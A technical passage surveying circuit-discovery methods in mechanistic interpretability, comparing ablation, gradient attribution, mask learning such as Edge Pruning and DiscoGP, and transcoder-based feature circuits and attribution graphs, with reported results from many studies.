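Exact ablation did badly on Qwen, even though the other methods are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues point out that they ran it on fewer prompts because it is so slow, and that it scores each edge as if all the others were still present. They also tested a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. EAP-IG with blended activations was best at identifying the right edges in that model, and exact ablation did worse than random scores.

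CMD barely reflects the faithfulness of very small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand. It measures area over the whole range of circuit sizes, and circuits with less than 1 percent of the edges make up only 1 percent of that range. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness at all those sizes would score only about 0.01 worse.

This may explain why ACDC, which was not among the benchmark's baselines, looks much better than EAP-IG in a direct comparison of small circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79 to 99 percent of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2 to 15 percent.

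Results on GPT-2 small support the same conclusion. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested EAP-IG circuits of different sizes on IOI, and the smallest to reach a faithfulness of 0.85 had 6,498 edges. An ACDC circuit with 402 edges was almost as faithful under interchange ablation, scoring 0.89 compared with 0.91 for the EAP-IG circuit. The larger EAP-IG circuit did reproduce more of the model's mistakes, giving the same wrong answer in 51 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for ACDC. For finding a small circuit, gradient scores seem most useful for narrowing down the edges before a greedy search, as Syed and colleagues suggested.

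All these comparisons use altered prompts, which researchers must design for each task. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes its scores without them. The researchers reword each prompt several ways, average the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights, and look for directions that these averages share across prompts. A part scores highly if the gradients in its layer consistently point the same way and the part accounts for much of the shared directions.

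On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, this method did about as well as the EAP methods or better, and its ten highest-ranked heads for IOI in GPT-2 small all belonged to the known circuit. But it ranks only attention heads and MLP weight matrices, so finding the edges between them requires another method.

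## How can a circuit be found by learning what to remove?

Ablation tests and gradient scores mostly judge one part of a model at a time. Mask learning searches for the whole set of parts together. The researcher freezes the model's weights, attaches an adjustable gate to every part and trains only the gates, by gradient descent, to minimise

error of the masked model + λ × size of the mask

Each gate is a mask value that can change during training, and a larger λ gives a smaller circuit.

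The error can be the number of wrong answers (in a smooth form), the KL divergence from the full model, or the preservation error |f − f′| of a single feature. Gradient scores can't use the last two because their gradients are zero in the full model. Mask learning can use them because many gates are below 1 during training, so the masked model differs from the full one and the gradient is informative. The methods below all preserve outputs or labels, but the same procedure would work for a feature.

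### Making gates switch on or off

The capped sum from the discussion of redundant inputs, y = min(1, a + b) with a = b = 1.5, can serve as an example. Each input has a gate, the error is |1 − y|, and λ is 0.1.

| Gates on a and b | y | Error | Size penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

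The best on/off mask keeps one input, whereas scoring each input separately would have dropped both. But gradient descent requires gates that can vary smoothly between 0 and 1, and with such gates the loss is lower when both are set to 1/3. Rounding these gates to the nearest whole number sets both to 0, so y falls to 0.

The usual remedy is the hard-concrete distribution, which Christos Louizos, Max Welling and Diederik Kingma introduced in 2017. Each gate becomes random, and training adjusts a number θ that controls how likely it is to be open:

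s = σ((ln(u / (1 − u)) + θ) / β), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second line stretches that range slightly at both ends, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so z is often exactly 0 or 1. At the standard setting of β = 0.66, a gate with θ = 0 is fully closed 17 percent of the time and fully open 17 percent of the time. With θ = 3, it is fully open 80 percent of the time and fully closed 1 percent.

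The size penalty is the probability that the gate is not zero, which changes smoothly with θ. A gate that is a third open now adds as much to the penalty as one that is fully open, so leaving a gate partly open no longer reduces the penalty. After training, the researcher fixes every gate at 0 or 1.

The straight-through estimator instead rounds s to 0 or 1 whenever the model runs, but calculates the gradient as if it had not rounded. If s = 0.7, the gate is fully open, yet training can still lower s a little at a time until it drops below 0.5 and the gate closes. The model therefore always runs with a true on/off mask. However, the gradient is inexact, because small changes in s usually have no effect on the gate.

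### Masking weights

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used hard-concrete gates to find out what the language model BERT had learned about grammar. The standard method was to train a classifier, called a probe. A probe with a hidden layer can learn much of the task by itself, so its success is weak evidence of what BERT had learned. Cao and colleagues instead learned which of BERT's weights to set to zero, and trained only a simple output layer on top.

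Their method, subnetwork probing, can put a gate on every weight, every neuron or every whole matrix. In the main comparison, they put gates on neurons. As a control, they ran both kinds of probe on a copy of BERT with random weights, which had no learned structure to find. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Task | Mask, trained BERT | Mask, random BERT | Classifier, trained BERT | Classifier, random BERT |
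|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 71.5 | 90.3 | 69.2 |
| Sentence structure | 86.9 | 39.8 | 76.7 | 42.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 30.8 | 84.8 | 53.3 |

The mask scored higher than the classifier on trained BERT and, on two of the tasks, lower on random BERT. Both differences favour the mask as a measure of what BERT had learned. The scores on random BERT were still well above zero, so a mask and an output layer can achieve some success even when BERT itself is untrained.

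The surviving weights for parts of speech lay in earlier layers than those for sentence structure, and those for names lay later still. In a model with a random encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers. For parts of speech and sentence structure, Cao and colleagues got high accuracy from just 72 gates, one for each large matrix.

### Masking edges

A weight mask can't cut the connection between two particular components of a transformer, because each component receives the sum of earlier outputs. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, puts the gates on the edges instead. This requires keeping the outputs separate, up to 157 vectors per token in GPT-2 small. Each component then receives its own sum of them, in which each edge's gate mixes the normal output with the output on the altered prompt. This is the interchange ablation that ACDC uses, except that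 a gate can be partly open during training.

With edge gates alone, the search often stalled while many edges remained. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a gate for each node and multiplied each edge's gate by the gate of the node it comes from, so an edge survives only if both are open. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, and closing its node gate removes them all at once.

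They also replaced the fixed λ with a target for the share of edges removed, and raised that target from zero during training. The penalty grows as long as the mask misses the target. Training tends to settle slightly below the target, so they often set the target above 100 percent to keep the penalty pushing the mask to remove more edges.

The error is the KL divergence from the full model. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit with 1.2 percent of the edges that was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2 percent. On IOI with one template and on gendered pronouns, the methods were about equal until the circuits became very small. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that testing edges one at a time and estimating their effects linearly are both good enough for such simple tasks.

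The next comparison fixes the share kept at 3.4 percent on the 30-template task, with each method running on one H100 GPU.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Picking one of the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning beat guessing here. Its running time barely changes with the amount of data because it takes 3,000 training steps either way, repeating the same examples many times when there are only 200. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the circuits on separate prompts, whereas earlier studies had tested circuits on the prompts used to find them.

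Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two transformers that Conmy and colleagues had used to test ACDC. Both were compiled with a tool called Tracr, one to calculate what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x and the other to reverse a list. ACDC had recovered both circuits too, so this result is more a check that Edge Pruning works than evidence that it is better than ACDC.

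In the largest test, CodeLlama-13B had to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or (not False)". Bhaskar and colleagues extracted one circuit using prompts that gave an instruction and another using prompts that gave three solved examples, then tested each circuit on both kinds of prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Circuit | Edges | Instruction | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
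| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| From instruction prompts | 1,041 | 79.3 | 74.5 |
| From solved examples | 1,464 | 75.8 | 87.3 |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5 | 68.3 |

Each circuit contains less than 0.04 percent of the model's edges and scores within three points of the full model on its own kind of prompt. The two circuits share 653 edges, which make up 62.7 percent of the smaller circuit, over 1,700 times the overlap expected by chance. These shared edges alone preserve most of the performance, so the model probably relies on much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

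A thousand edges are still a lot to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues managed to describe one pair of heads. The first attends from "and" or "or" back to the value before it, and the second attends from the next value back to the operator. Each search ran for about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

### Masking weights and edges together

DiscoGP learns weight masks and edge masks together, using the straight-through estimator. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) present its latest version in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*. They call the result a sheaf, a set of weights and edges that performs the task on its own when everything else is set to zero. They use zeros because they think average or altered activations still carry too much information about the task.

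Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- **Faithfulness:** −ln p(ŷ), where ŷ is the full model's answer and p is the probability the circuit gives it.
- **Completeness:** −(1/K) Σ_k ln p̃(y_k), where p̃ is the probability that the rest of the model, without the circuit, gives to each of K possible answers.
- **Sparsity:** the average of σ(l) over the weight gates plus the same average over the edge gates, where l is the number that training adjusts for each gate.

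The completeness loss is smallest when the rest of the model gives every answer the same probability. With two answers, the loss is 0.69 if the rest of the model splits the probability 50–50 and 1.20 if it splits it 90–10. The loss pushes the search to include in the circuit every part that could do the task, so that the remaining parts perform no better than chance.

Yu and colleagues tested DiscoGP on GPT-2 small. The first two tasks in the table test grammatical agreement, as in "Katherine can't help herself" and "this sketch". The last covers 12 kinds of factual question, such as the capital of a country, and includes only those questions the full model answers correctly. All figures are percentages.

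| Task | Accuracy | Accuracy of the rest | Weights kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | 98.5 | 49.9 | 1.58 | 3.88 |
| Noun number | 95.3 | 51.7 | 0.19 | 1.92 |
| IOI | 100 | 49.2 | 1.79 | 2.03 |
| Facts (training questions) | 93.1 | 0.6 | 2.77 | 2.91 |

How much it helps to combine edge and weight masks depends on the task. On IOI, edge masks alone also reached 100 percent, with 2.97 percent of the edges. When an adjective stood between the determiner and the noun, as in "those good documentaries", edge masks alone reached 50.3 percent, weight masks alone 94.7 percent and both together 95.5 percent, so most of the gain over edge masks came from the weight mask.

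The factual circuits did much worse on questions that were not used in the search. Across the 12 kinds of question, accuracy averaged 93 percent on the training questions but about 78 percent on new ones. When the question was which place a city is the capital of, accuracy fell from 94.6 to 57.7 percent. Yu and colleagues expected some drop, because models store different facts in different neurons. Such a circuit is partly a record of the facts used to find it, which makes it less convincing as a general mechanism for recalling capitals.

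In the factual circuits, MLPs kept far more weights than attention heads did, especially in the lower layers. In the upper layers, most surviving edges between the two component types ran from MLPs to heads. Yu and colleagues see this as support for a two-stage account, in which early MLPs retrieve a fact and later heads carry it to the output.

However, part of this pattern comes from the model's architecture. An MLP in GPT-2 small has twice as many weights as all the heads in its layer. In the top layer, 396 possible edges run from earlier MLPs to the heads' inputs, and 144 run from heads to the MLP. In the bottom layer, the numbers are 0 and 12. Even a random mask would contain more MLP-to-head edges towards the top. Comparing the share of each type that is kept would be a better test than comparing the number kept.

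Combining all the weights and edges of two circuits for different grammar tasks produced a larger circuit that scored between 80 and 100 percent on each task. The two pronoun circuits, one for gender and one for number, shared 18 percent of their combined edges but less than 1 percent of their combined weights. They may route information in similar ways while using different stored knowledge.

### Cheaper searches

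*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) puts gates on nodes ranging from whole attention and MLP layers to heads and single neurons. Closing a large node's gate also removes everything inside it. The error combines the KL divergence with a penalty for too small a margin between the right and wrong answers. Removed nodes take their values from an altered prompt, as in Edge Pruning, but each node sends the same output to every component that reads it, so the method doesn't need to store separate residual-stream contributions.

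This makes the search much faster and reduces its memory use. On GPT-2 small, the search took 350 seconds and 6.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2,756 seconds and 33 gigabytes for Edge Pruning and 2,926 seconds and 18 gigabytes for DiscoGP. It also ran on Llama 3.1-8B with a single 40-gigabyte GPU.

| Task and method | Heads kept | MLP layers kept | Hidden MLP neurons kept | Accuracy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
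| IOI, Edge Pruning | 57% | 100% | 100% | 95.2% | 0.169 |
| IOI, node pruning | 24% | 50% | 26% | 95.8% | 0.466 |
| Greater-than, Edge Pruning | 25% | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 0.044 |
| Greater-than, node pruning | 6% | 50% | 9% | 99.2% | 0.048 |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward node pruning, because Haider and colleagues count a node as removed by Edge Pruning only if it has lost all its connections, and Edge Pruning has no gates for neurons. On IOI, the smaller circuit's probabilities also differ more from the full model's. But the table shows that a circuit diagram that includes a whole MLP may contain mostly neurons that the task doesn't need.

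Some of the smallest gates are harder to interpret. Haider and colleagues put gates on hidden neurons and also on the 768 numbers that each MLP adds to the residual stream. These numbers are coordinates of the stream, so which ones remain after pruning depends on a choice of axes that one could rotate without changing the model.

Another way to save time is to start with scores that are quick to compute. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) first run EAP and discard only the edges with very low scores. They then run Edge Pruning on the rest, with gates that start more open for edges with higher scores. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with 6 percent of the edges kept, this took 1,579 seconds, 46 percent less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. The KL divergence was practically the same (0.188 compared with 0.190).

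The lenient cut-off matters because EAP gives low scores to the heads that steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name, and a small EAP circuit leaves some of them out. The hybrid kept all four of these heads. Gu and colleagues tested the method on only this task and model and haven't tuned the cut-off, so it is unclear how safe the cut-off is for other tasks or models.

The memory needed for DiscoGP's edge masks grows about 16-fold when the number of layers and the number of heads per layer both double. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) encountered this problem when they applied DiscoGP to speech models in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*. They reduced the growth to about 8-fold by letting attention heads read only from the current and previous layer, while MLPs could still read from all earlier ones. Accuracy mostly held up. When they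 restricted the MLPs as well, one model's accuracy at recognising vowels fell from 89 to 42 percent.

### Weights, nodes or edges?

| Gates on | Number in GPT-2 small | What the mask identifies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | about 85 million | The parameters a task needs | No separate routes between components, and the most freedom to fit the examples |
| Nodes | about 55,000 | The heads, layers and neurons a task needs | No information on which nodes communicate |
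| Edges | about 32,500 | The routes between components | High memory use, and whole heads and MLPs left unexplained |

The number of edges grows quickly with the number of components, so it makes sense to prune nodes first and then prune the edges that remain. Haider and colleagues tried this and removed a further 3.7 percentage points of the edges on IOI.

In an ordinary model, a weight mask rarely gives a readable diagram, because a neuron stays in the circuit if even one of its weights survives. Haider and colleagues found that DiscoGP's IOI circuit kept nearly all of the model's MLP neurons. Weight masks are now also used in models trained to have mostly zero weights, which leave far fewer weights to consider.

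### New solutions from old parts

Every mask-learning method uses an optimiser that is rewarded for good answers and may combine the model's parts in a way the model never does. Haider and colleagues compare this danger to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large enough random network contains subnetworks that can do a task without training.

Wei and colleagues tested DiscoGP on HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two speech models that turn recordings into vectors. They compared three set-ups: the full trained model with a simple classifier on top, a DiscoGP circuit from that model, and a DiscoGP circuit from a network whose weights and classifier were all random. The table shows the accuracy of each on new recordings, in percent.

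| Model and task | Full trained model | Its circuit | Circuit from a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, 15 vowels | 79.8 | 89.2 | 77.3 |
| HuBERT, 24 consonants | 78.2 | 79.4 | 57.4 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 15 vowels | 55.3 | 85.6 | 74.3 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0, 24 consonants | 48.1 | 81.2 | 57.6 |

Wei and colleagues stress the gap between the last two columns, which shows that the circuits use something the models learned in training. But choosing what to remove was also a form of training. A mask over random weights got 74 percent or more of the vowels right, while guessing would get about 7 percent. For Wav2Vec 2.0, that mask did better than the full trained model. A circuit that raises accuracy from 55 to 86 percent with the same classifier also can't be a copy of what the full model does.

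In language models too, an optimiser can find many different circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran DiscoGP's edge search on IOI twice, the second time with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both scored 100 percent. They shared 96 edges, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share. In 20 runs without the penalty, each starting from different random values, the circuits averaged 987 edges, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

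These two circuits also show a weakness in the completeness loss. Removing the first circuit leaves more than 90 percent of the second one's edges, yet the remaining model does no better than guessing. The search can evidently satisfy the loss by removing edges whose absence disrupts the model, without finding everything that can do the task.

How much circuits vary between runs depends on what the search has to match. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI from several random starts. The least similar pair of circuits shared 34 percent of their combined edges when the search had to match the full model's probabilities for every token, but 6 percent when it only had to get the answer right. Bhaskar and colleagues, who also matched all the probabilities, found overlaps of mostly 50 to 70 percent between 12 runs. Matching the whole output rules out many alternative circuits, but it also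 makes circuits larger.

The choice of ablation also matters. Haider and colleagues argue that setting activations to zero puts the model in an unnatural state and can lead to new solutions, while using activations from an altered prompt pushes it towards the wrong answer. Bhaskar and colleagues check their circuits directly by ablating each edge in both the circuit and the full model. Edges that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit, but some edges mattered only in the circuit.

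Chen and colleagues found a circuit of only three edges by intersecting many IOI circuits and searching the 11 edges that remained. These three edges connect the embeddings to the first MLP, that MLP to the values of head 10.7, and that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, the circuit picks the right name 86.7 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as one that lowers the score of the name it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so it should attend to all tokens equally. Because the repeated name occurs twice, the head would lower its score twice as much, leaving the other name with the higher score. If the circuit works this way, it solves IOI by counting names, using a head that works against the right answer in the full model.

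## Can circuits be built from learned features?

The circuits described so far consist of the model's own parts: weights, neurons, heads and the edges between them. These may be the wrong units, because a head or an MLP layer does many unrelated jobs and many neurons are polysemantic. Features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can serve as the nodes of a circuit instead. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers rated the SAE features of a small language model as significantly more interpretable than its neurons.

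### What the learned features replace

In symbols, an SAE writes an activation vector x as

x = f_1(x) v_1 + … + f_n(x) v_n + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a fixed direction, f_i(x) is the strength of feature i, b is a constant vector and ε(x) is the error. Training makes the error small and penalises the total strength of the features, so that most are zero on any one input. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as x has dimensions.

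The SAE only describes a vector, and the model's MLPs still do the computing. This makes circuits hard to trace, because an SAE feature usually combines many neurons. A link between two SAE features on either side of an MLP runs through all those neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Gradients can measure the link on one text, but the result may differ on another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates some later feature. A test on one text can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature.

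Their solution is the transcoder, which imitates the MLP layer itself:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, and z(x) lists the strengths of the features. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i(x)

A transcoder is a wider MLP in which few neurons are active at once. Feature i has a read vector r_i (row i of W_enc), which determines how strongly the feature activates, and a write vector w_i (column i of W_dec), which the feature adds to the residual stream.

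Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Inserting a transcoder harmed the model's predictions no more than inserting an SAE with the same number of active features. In a blind comparison, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

### Tracing one chosen feature

Transcoders bring back the original aim of feature-preserving pruning, a circuit for one chosen feature. Before the bias and the ReLU, a transcoder feature is the projection of the MLP's input onto r, as in the definition f(x) = h(x) · v. The residual stream is a sum, so this projection is also a sum, with one term for everything that earlier parts wrote. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j at the same token is

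z_i × (w_i · r_j)

The first factor depends on the text. The second is a fixed number calculated from the transcoders' weights. Their product is again activation times gradient, except that the gradient no longer changes with the input. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same formula for image transformers and adds the condition that the formula gives a share of j's activation only when j is active.

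Suppose feature A has strength 3 and write vector (1, 2), and feature B has strength 2 and write vector (2, −1). The target has read vector (1, 1) and bias −4. A contributes 3 × 3 = 9 and B contributes 2 × 1 = 2. If nothing else writes to the stream, the target's activation is 9 + 2 − 4 = 7. Without A, the sum would be −2 and the ReLU would set the activation to 0.

Features at earlier tokens act through attention heads. The contribution of token s through a head is

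(attention to s) × (W_OV^T r_j) · x_s

where W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices and x_s is the stream at token s. The product W_OV^T r_j is another direction in the residual stream, so one can trace it back in the same way. The search starts from the target, keeps the largest contributors, repeats the step for each of them and merges the resulting paths into a graph.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small without looking at the texts that activated them. One was feature 355 in layer 8. On token 37 of a certain text it had a strength of 11.91, and the search led back to these features:

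| Token | Contributing features | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Two in layer 0, one in layer 6 | Semicolons |
| 36 | One in layer 0 | Years, such as 1973 and 1971 |
| 35 | One in layer 6 | Surnames |
| 31 | One in layer 0 | An opening parenthesis |

To identify the layer-0 features, they multiplied each feature's read vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and looked at the tokens that scored highest. The surname feature had strong fixed connections from layer-0 features for Eastern European and English surnames. They guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in citations before they looked at the text, and the token was the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

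This is good evidence that the traced paths are informative, since the researchers could not fit their explanation to the text. But they checked only the description and did not run the traced parts alone to see whether these reproduce the feature's values.

They came closer to such a test on the greater-than task, where they kept a few units of MLP 10 and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features preserved more of the model's performance than neurons did. Adding the 24th feature, which raised all years about equally, caused a sharp drop in performance. Even the whole transcoder did not restore the model's original performance.

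### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues instead train SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, then build circuits in which each SAE feature and each error ε(x) is a node. Because they include the errors, the rewritten model computes exactly what the original does. They score the nodes with ten-step integrated gradients and keep those above a threshold, then score the edges and filter them with a second threshold.

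Marks and colleagues tested feature circuits on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should be followed by "does" rather than "do". They measured faithfulness with mean ablation. They left the first two layers intact because features there respond to specific words that may not recur in new sentences. A feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half.

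The comparison is biased toward the features, because a single error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. The errors made up 1 to 15 percent of the variation in the activations. Removing the errors from the attention and MLP layers did moderate damage to the model, but removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted it.

Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. Some detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause between the subject and the verb, and others favour a matching verb. The circuit is easy to follow, but its faithfulness was only 0.21.

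Removing features can also be useful. Marks and colleagues studied a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses, but its training data let it rely on gender instead. They ablated the features in its circuit that a person judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, its accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, and its agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance.

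### Attribution graphs

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended transcoder circuits to larger models. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each feature read from one layer and write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here a^ℓ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer ℓ, and ŷ^ℓ is the estimate of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. If a model repeats the same information across consecutive layers, one CLT feature can represent all the repetitions.

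Researchers replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of 10 million features, and the most likely next token matched the original model's in about 50 percent of cases. They tested this on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. To correct the mismatch when studying a single prompt, they add the CLT's error back at every layer and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at the original model's values. This local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

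An attribution graph shows a model's computation. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely next tokens. Each edge equals the source's strength times a fixed weight, which sums all the direct paths to the target, including those through attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to the feature's value before the threshold is applied.

Such a graph can have millions of edges. To prune it, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If a node receives +6, −2 and +2, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With these shares in a matrix A, the total influence over paths of every length is

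B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^(−1) − I

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

Two scores measure how much the features explain. The replacement score is the share of the input tokens' influence on the output that never passes through an error node. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. For one example prompt, the CLT graph scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness, while a graph from ordinary one-layer transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. In an acronym example, completeness was 0.70 for a graph pruned to 55 nodes and 0.87 for one with 236 nodes.

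These scores are computed from the graph's weights, not by running the pruned graph as a circuit. They also depend on how many features are active. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts, and the one with the worst reconstruction came second on the replacement score because it used more features per token. The top-ranked one, which shares a fixed budget of active features across layers, scored 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than its one-layer counterpart.

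The product of write and read vectors is the same for every text, but on its own it is an unreliable map of the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues found large products between features that never activate together. Millions of features share one stream, so some overlap by accident. Giving more weight to pairs that are active together made the connections easier to interpret.

A graph can also end at an internal feature instead of a word. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained probes to find directions for concepts such as toxicity, then used a CLT to trace the value h · v. They also traced the next token for the same prompts, then ablated the features that appeared in only one of the two graphs. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the toxicity-only features cut the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the token-only features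 changed the token every time and left the toxicity score at 101.8.

Some separation is expected because the researchers chose each group for its absence from the other graph. But the effect is large enough to show that a circuit for a model's next token can leave out the computation of a feature inside the model. Results for truthfulness were weaker. Removing the truthfulness-only features changed the next token in 25 percent of cases in Gemma and barely changed the truthfulness score in Llama-3.2-1B.

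The compute needed to train CLTs limits the use of these graphs. Each model needs its own CLT, and Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for the 9B version. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, say that such graphs mostly work only for short prompts. For transcripts of AI agents averaging over 12,000 tokens, they used relevance propagation without transcoders, but each node of their graphs is a whole activation vector rather than a feature.

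### Pruning before interpreting

Describing a feature in words is expensive when another language model writes and tests the description. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, therefore prune CLT features first and interpret only the survivors. Their scoring rule, Feature Attribution Patching (FAP), is edge attribution patching applied to what a feature writes. The score of feature f at token t is

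S(f, t) = Σ_s (Δa_f(t) × W_f^(s)) · ∂L/∂h_s(t)

Δa_f(t) is the difference in the feature's strength between the original and altered prompts, W_f^(s) is what the feature writes to place s in the residual stream, and L is the task measure. For each prompt, the method keeps the K feature occurrences with the largest absolute scores.

A variant, FAP-Synergy, reconsiders features near the cut-off. It estimates how much a borderline feature b adds in combination with a feature c that is already safe:

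Syn(b, c) = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

M is how much of the task measure the given features recover. In the AND gate from the discussion of redundant inputs, restoring either input alone gives 0 and restoring both gives 1, so the synergy is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. In the OR gate, restoring either input or both gives 1, so the synergy is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. FAP-Synergy takes the median synergy over eight sampled partners, rescales it, and, if it is positive, adds three times the result to the feature's rescaled FAP score, so redundancy does not lower a feature's score.

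The baselines were the size of each feature's activation, ACDC-style ablation of one feature at a time, and a version of RelP for CLT features. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model on IOI (lower is better).

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B, K = 50 | Llama-3.2-1B, K = 200 | Gemma-2-2B, K = 50 | Gemma-2-2B, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 1.59 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
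| One-at-a-time ablation | 1.26 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RelP | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| FAP | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

Synergy helps only when K is small. With 50 occurrences it did about as well as FAP with 75, and by K = 200 the difference was gone. One-at-a-time ablation did well at small K but hardly improved as K grew, because most single ablations had no effect. To match 100 occurrences chosen by FAP, Chen and colleagues needed about 4,000 chosen at random from the active ones.

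In one case, FAP-Synergy rescued a feature that detects tokens starting with J. That feature had positive synergy with a detector of given names and negative synergy with a detector of "Jacob".

Chen and colleagues estimate that needing 50 occurrences instead of 75 cuts the work of interpretation by a third. This is uncertain, because the work depends on the number of different features across all prompts, and the same feature can occur many times. The circuits are also far from complete. On Llama, FAP-Synergy's faithfulness was 0.30 at K = 50, compared with 0.27 for FAP and 0.15 for RelP. FAP-Synergy reached only 0.43 at K = 200.

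### Does the circuit describe the model or its replacement?

The main objection to all transcoder circuits is that they explain the transcoder rather than the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs can't show whether a circuit also explains the model, because two different mechanisms may give the same outputs in every test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) raises the objection about the fixed product w_i · r_j, which is a property of the transcoder. No one has derived a limit on how far the transcoder's errors can distort the contributions calculated from it.

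One way to handle the errors is to include them as nodes, as Marks and colleagues and Ameisen and colleagues do. The output then matches the model's exactly, and the error nodes show how much the features leave out. They don't explain the missing part, because an error node in an attribution graph has no inputs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. An exact match in output also doesn't prove that the features work as the model does.

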